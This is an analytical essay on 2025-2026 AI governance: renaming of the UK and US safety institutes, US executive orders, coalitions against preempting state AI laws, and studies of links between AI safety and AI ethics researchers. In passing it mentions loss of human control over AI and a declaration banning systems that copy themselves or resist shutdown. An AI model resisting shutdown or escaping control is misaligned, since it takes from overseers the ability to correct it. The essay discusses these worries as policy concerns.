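On 14 February, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

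Kyle argued that people and businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, so security and growth went together. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also gave a reason for dropping bias from the institute's work: its staff are scientists and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", which is a job for politicians. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) added in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

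Hogarth's account omits that the institute's original remit included bias and misinformation. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, found that the institute had even invited grant applications on subjects such as AI that reinforces social biases in transport or emergency services. Kyle's argument about politicians is better, since parliaments and courts do decide which kinds of unequal treatment are unlawful. But checking whether a model rejects one group of applicants more often than another is ordinary testing, which the institute's scientists were well placed to do.

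The institute's work on loss of control changed less than some reports suggested. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to be working on the danger of AI "running amok". But in Munich, Kyle included "how AI could undermine human control" in its research and called the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic". In his letter to Onwurah, he cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore kept the AI safety camp's most distinctive worry after dropping "safety" from its name, but it gained no new powers. Kyle said the institute had found every model it tested vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, and in the same speech he promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

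Kyle also continued to address present harms. He set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, citing fraudsters who had used live deepfakes on a video call to steal $25 million. The institute took up cases in which a criminal or a hostile state turns AI against the public. It left out routine uses of AI by employers, landlords and police forces, where AI ethics researchers had found most of their examples of harm. These uses did not fit easily into a definition of security as protection from attackers.

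Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he points to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warns that neglecting such bias could turn the public against AI. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, was worried about the security work. She wrote that frontier models used in defence can be hacked and can leak sensitive training data, and that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" might lead to their approval before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. In the press release that announced the UK institute's new name, the government had also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute studies.

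### The American institute loses "safety" and "fairness"

In the United States, NIST changed the AI Safety Institute's research programme before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. In early March, NIST sent a new cooperative agreement to members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that helped develop its tests and guidelines. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST told scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

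The deletion removed terms that both camps used, but AI ethics lost more. The previous agreement had strongly encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic position, so the field lost a research task as well as two phrases. Researchers can still test whether a model helps people make a pathogen without using the word "safety", but it is much harder to study discrimination without talking about fairness.

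For a while the institute looked likely to lose its staff as well. Its director had left, its employees did not go to Paris, and NIST was reportedly preparing to dismiss 497 people. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, said in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that cutting AI safety staff "would be a mistake" because the new government would need technical experts to carry out even a different policy.

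On 3 June, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He says in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute could not block a model's release. Much of its testing continued. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

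The word "demonstrable" mattered to the AI safety camp because loss of control is the risk that sceptics consider least demonstrated. Lutnick left it off the list, although he told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. He also didn't mention algorithmic discrimination, though Biden's White House had wanted the institute to write guidance on it. He gave CAISI the new diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* argues that this put the international network of safety institutes in doubt, since a body with that mission has little reason to cooperate on common rules.

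### The action plan and "woke AI"

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January appeared in July. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, the plan required NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Federal agencies were to buy large language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias".

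Trump put the purchasing rule into an executive order on 23 July, telling an audience in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order defines partisan bias to include DEI, critical race theory (an academic approach to racism in law and institutions) and "transgenderism", and describes them as "an existential threat to reliable AI". The order thus used the ethics camp's word "bias" and the safety camp's word "existential" against AI ethics.

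Biden had extended his protections against discrimination to private companies mainly through government purchasing, which Trump now used to discourage some of the same work. A developer that adjusts a model to stop it reproducing racial stereotypes might reasonably worry that an official would call the adjustment ideological, and that it could lose a federal contract as a result. The order posed no comparable risk to AI safety work, because testing whether a model will help with biological weapons has no obvious connection to DEI.

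| Change in 2025 | AI ethics lost | AI safety lost | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Executive Order 14110, January | Instructions to agencies on civil rights, workers and consumers | Compulsory reports from developers of the largest models | Discrimination law; rules on agencies' own AI, subject to revision |
| Paris summit, February | American and British support for the statement | Planned risk thresholds; attention to weapons and loss of control | Language on rights, work and energy; a mention of the Seoul promises |
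| UK institute's renaming, February | Work on bias | The word "safety" | Research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| US research agreement, March | "Responsible AI", "AI fairness" and work on discriminatory models | The term "AI safety" | The consortium |
| US institute's renaming, June | Any role in guidance on discrimination | The word "safety"; any mention of loss of control | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
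| AI Action Plan and "woke AI" order, July | References to DEI and misinformation in NIST's guide; support through federal purchasing | Little directly | Government testing of frontier models |

### Were both camps weakened?

Both camps were weaker by August 2025 than a year earlier, and their hope of binding rules had faded most. Developers of frontier models no longer had to report to the American government, and nobody had turned the Seoul promises into law. British ministers still spoke of an "ambition" to legislate.

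But the two governments kept the parts of AI safety that suited a national security policy. Defence and intelligence officials already worried about pathogens and hackers, so they could value tests for these risks without accepting the safety camp's beliefs about superintelligence. AI ethics had no comparable support within government. Many of its complaints were about how the state itself polices people, runs benefits and buys software, and in Washington a wider campaign against DEI had begun to target its language.

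The year also offers a test of the distraction argument. If talk of existential risk had been keeping present harms off the agenda, its fall from favour should have helped AI ethics. In Paris it did, a little, as work and energy received some of the attention that frontier risk had received at Bletchley. In London and Washington, officials dropped bias when they dropped the word "safety", and they dropped bias more thoroughly. This is weak evidence against the idea that the camps were competing for a fixed amount of official concern, because Trump won office for reasons unrelated to AI and would probably have opposed work on discrimination whatever the safety camp had said in 2023.

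### What came back in 2026

After the Paris summit, the forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the swing away from AI safety would be temporary, because sweeping changes of consensus "rarely last". He was right about Washington, but the summits changed less. Tegmark had asked for the next one to "reset the conversation", but India held it in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, with "safety" still missing from the title.

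In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the action plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a "sharp change" from the policy of rapid innovation without guardrails, and cites reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 then provided for classified benchmarks of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the criticism that the order lets the same officials set the standards and verify them, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Discussion of guardrails in Washington continued into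 the autumn.

The concerns that returned were mostly those of AI safety, in their national security form. On 29 May, NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, gave the consortium a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and restarted its group on chemical and biological security. Another group has "Bias Effects" in its title, but its listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, not discrimination. Its purpose is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

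The AI ethics camp regained one thing it had lost, a restriction on surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a memorandum of 6 June that bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against American citizens. Trump's earlier directives had no such restriction. The ban does not cover lawful surveillance, the kind AI ethics researchers have most often tried to change.

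## Have the two camps moved closer?

AI ethics and AI safety groups have moved closer in American politics since 2025, mainly by opposing the same attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. They share fewer ideas than that alliance suggests, and most of their researchers still work separately. Several of the best-known AI ethics researchers stayed out of a much broader coalition that the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026.

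### The fight over state laws

On 14 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved, as part of President Trump's budget bill, a moratorium that would bar states and local governments from enforcing their own laws on AI systems, AI models or automated decision systems for ten years. The committee offered no federal protections in their place. The Markup cites a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016. The moratorium covered both programs that rank job applicants and frontier models, so each camp stood to lose laws it cared about.

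Five days later, the campaign group Demand Progress and more than 140 other organisations asked House leaders to reject the proposal, according to its *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The National Consumer Law Center's copy of the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), lists DAIR, the research institute Data & Society and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights among the signatories. The youth-led Encode AI and the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also signed. Both are closer to AI safety but also campaign on present harms. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI did not sign.

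The signatories wrote mostly about present harms: algorithmic discrimination, biased health care decisions, sexualised chatbot conversations with children, and deepfakes. They also mentioned "unpredictable safety risks" and warned that uncontrolled AI could help people attack infrastructure or produce biological weapons. They did not raise loss of control, so an AI ethics group could sign without accepting the AI safety camp's most disputed claim.

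Other groups campaigned in parallel. On 21 May, Encode, Common Sense Media (2025) and two other groups led 77 organisations in objecting to the AI moratorium on behalf of children. In June, the Leadership Conference led more than 50 civil rights organisations in a letter about algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* reports that the groups feared losing laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent tests or accuracy standards for facial recognition. Encode and ARI also helped organise a letter from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* puts the number of legislators at 260.

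Senate Republicans tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years and applying it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That margin overstates the earlier opposition. According to The Markup, a handful of Republicans had joined the Democrats, enough to defeat the measure because the Republican majority was slim. Those Republicans objected to deepfakes, lost jobs and the infringement of states' rights.

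Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America attributed the vote to pressure from groups as varied as the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. He was one of the campaigners, so he had reason to stress their influence, but his examples show that the alliance extended far beyond the AI safety and AI ethics camps, so the vote can't be credited to those two alone.

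The proposal returned in November, when House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill and Trump called for "one Federal Standard". JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) also describes a draft executive order that would create a task force to challenge state laws in court. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced that more than 250 organisations had joined it against the ban this time. The signatories of its letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), again include DAIR, Data & Society and Encode, and now also the AI Now Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI. ARI is not among them, but it publicised a separate letter from state lawmakers, which MacKenzie describes in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

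The AI Now Institute also ran its own campaign. Its *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* urged legislators to keep speaking out. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan later proposed another bill to override state laws, more than 130 groups opposed it, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

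The Future of Life Institute helped assemble a more unusual coalition in 2026. Its members wrote a declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, as the institute's Hardin (2026) explains in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. Supporters included unions, evangelical leaders, progressive campaigners and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. Those on human control come from AI safety: a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, mandatory off-switches, and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Others are close to what AI ethics researchers have asked for. They include limits on monopolies, people's right to remove their personal data from training sets, and legal liability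 for developers and the companies that use their systems.

In the preamble, the coalition also criticises an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. In 2024, Gebru and Torres had traced the drive to build AGI partly to transhumanism, which seeks to alter humanity through technology. The institute publicly distanced itself from that aim by endorsing the declaration.

But the principles do not mention bias or discrimination, the subjects AI ethics is best known for. They don't mention extinction or existential risk either, which may have made it easier for Meredith Whittaker, who had called AI existential risk a "ghost story", to sign as president of the Signal Foundation. Her signature is the clearest case of a prominent AI ethics figure joining an AI safety organisation in a common programme.

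Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major, who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, were not on the list of signatories as of May 2026. Neither was Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. The table shows which organisations signed the declaration and Demand Progress's two letters.

| Organisation | Letter, May 2025 | Letter, November 2025 | Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
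| DAIR | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | Yes | No |
| Leadership Conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TechEquity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARI | Yes | No | No, but one staff member signed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Yes |
| ControlAI | No | No | Yes |
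| PauseAI | No | No | Yes |

None of the three AI ethics research institutes in the table signed any of the same documents as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI or PauseAI. Consumer and advocacy groups such as Public Citizen, TechEquity and Encode connected the two camps, as they were willing to sign with either side. A missing signature is weak evidence of hostility, since an organisation may never have been asked or may have disliked another signatory. Still, the pattern fits an alliance at the edges of the two camps better than a reconciliation between their leaders.

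### What two opposing forecasts had in common

Two widely read works on the future of AI appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which progress speeds up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society gradually. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

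Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. The writers agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure or government decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also agreed that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous.

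The two sides still disagreed about what would happen after the next few years. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can but faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon because they thought building it would require long experience in the real world. They thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team also thought alignment would be essential because they expected other controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those controls.

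Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics of fast progress and do not speak for AI ethics, so the essay is not an agreement between AI safety and AI ethics. How fast someone expects AI to progress does not determine how much they care about discrimination. None of the eleven points concerns discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. Narayanan and Kapoor had also moved away from present harms, renaming their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, to reflect a new focus on AI's medium-term future.

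They had earlier explained in that newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find. They regard the two positions as complete worldviews with different accounts of how technology affects society. Someone who believes that AI does good or harm when people deploy it can try to manage the effects at that stage, even if the models improve very quickly, but someone who believes that self-improving AI will overcome outside obstacles cannot count on having time to do so. They warned that combining parts of each worldview could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They thought agreement on policy mattered more than agreement in beliefs, and their joint essay mostly takes that approach.

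### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They used the keywords to label each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed. For the co-authorship network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

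They found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties stayed within a camp. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors alone and 68.2 percent for ethics authors alone. (The overall figure is higher because a tie between the camps lowers both camps' figures but counts only once in the total.) If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half the ties would have stayed within one, so the separation is real.

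The 83.1 percent figure may overstate the separation between the camps. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the authors in the network as mixed, but the three percentages are consistent only if every tie joins people counted as safety or ethics. They must therefore have left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned them to a camp. If mixed authors were left out, the result describes only the two ends of the field.

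Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. They compared the results with two random baselines, one that shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and one that rewired the co-author ties but kept each author's number of ties the same.

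| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Connecting paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Paths through the top 1% after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top 1 percent of authors carry 58.0 percent of the paths, compared with 52.9 percent when the labels are random. Most of this dependence on a few people would therefore exist however one split the network's authors, and only about five points have to do with the divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also call the link fragile because the top authors' share falls to zero once the 100 best-connected people are removed, but it also falls to zero in both random versions.

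Their measure of distance gives a similarly modest result. Five steps or fewer connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0 percent.

Roytburg and Miller (2026) pooled all six years of data, so they cannot show whether the camps were moving closer or further apart. Their study appeared in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new professional body that aims to bring the two fields together. They welcomed its mission but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They proposed joint tracks, reviewers from both fields, and shared benchmarks that would test a model for fairness and resistance to misuse at the same time.

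### Whether papers engage with the other field

Researchers can engage with another field's ideas without writing papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers available by July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from AI safety researchers and laboratories. The study used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it addressed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

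Based on their scores, 95.4 percent of the papers fell into a category that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. Of the rest, 72 placed both fields' concerns side by side without examining the tensions between them, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 were confrontational. AI ethics produced 26 of the confrontational papers and AI safety produced six. Of the bridging papers, 38 came from AI safety and 21 from AI ethics.

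"Disengagement" is a harsh name for what the model detected, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, and a paper on noisy training data may have no reason to discuss them. The small categories also depend heavily on the model's judgement. The researchers checked 272 papers, including everything the model had first placed in the three small categories. Their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not independent. They checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers labelled as disengaged. If the model was wrong about 1% of the papers with that label, it missed about as many papers as it classed as confrontational.

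The finding that bridging papers are rare is more certain, because they would still be a small minority even if the model had missed several times as many as it found. Most of the 59 bridging papers are about values and governance, such as whose moral views an AI system should learn. None is about making models robust against attack, a subject that a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also provide the only evidence of change over time. They used a program to convert titles and abstracts into numerical representations of their meaning, then compared the two fields year by year. The texts became more similar, mostly because AI safety papers moved towards the average AI ethics paper. This could mean that safety researchers have taken up ethics subjects. It could also mean, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, that researchers in both fields now use AI tools that make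 their prose sound alike. Another likely cause is that both fields turned to studying large language models after ChatGPT's release, which would make their abstracts more similar even if the researchers still disagreed.

### Whether an alliance needs a shared philosophy

The case against a rapprochement rests on Gebru and Torres' charge that people in the AI safety movement use the language of safety to evade accountability. Anyone who accepts this charge will see a joint declaration as a way to lend the movement respectability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour closer cooperation, see a similar danger when groups work side by side without discussing their differences. One group can mention the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own priorities. A declaration that omits the word "discrimination" will not reassure an AI ethics researcher about this danger.

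The usual reply is that allies only need to want the same result. The organisations that opposed the moratorium in May 2025 wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but were united on this one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that groups can form broad coalitions without resolving their ideological differences. DAIR, for example, signed both letters alongside Encode, although its founder, Gebru, remained one of AI safety's harshest critics.

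That reply is convincing when allies are trying to stop a bill, because they all want the same vote. It is harder to apply to a new law, which has to specify what companies must disclose and what inspectors should look for. Independent audits are the most promising place to start, because people in both camps have asked for them since 2023. But Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* writers proposed audits of how safe a model is, and the declaration calls for independent oversight of systems that people might not be able to control. AI ethics groups would also want auditors to check whom a system turns down for a job or a loan.
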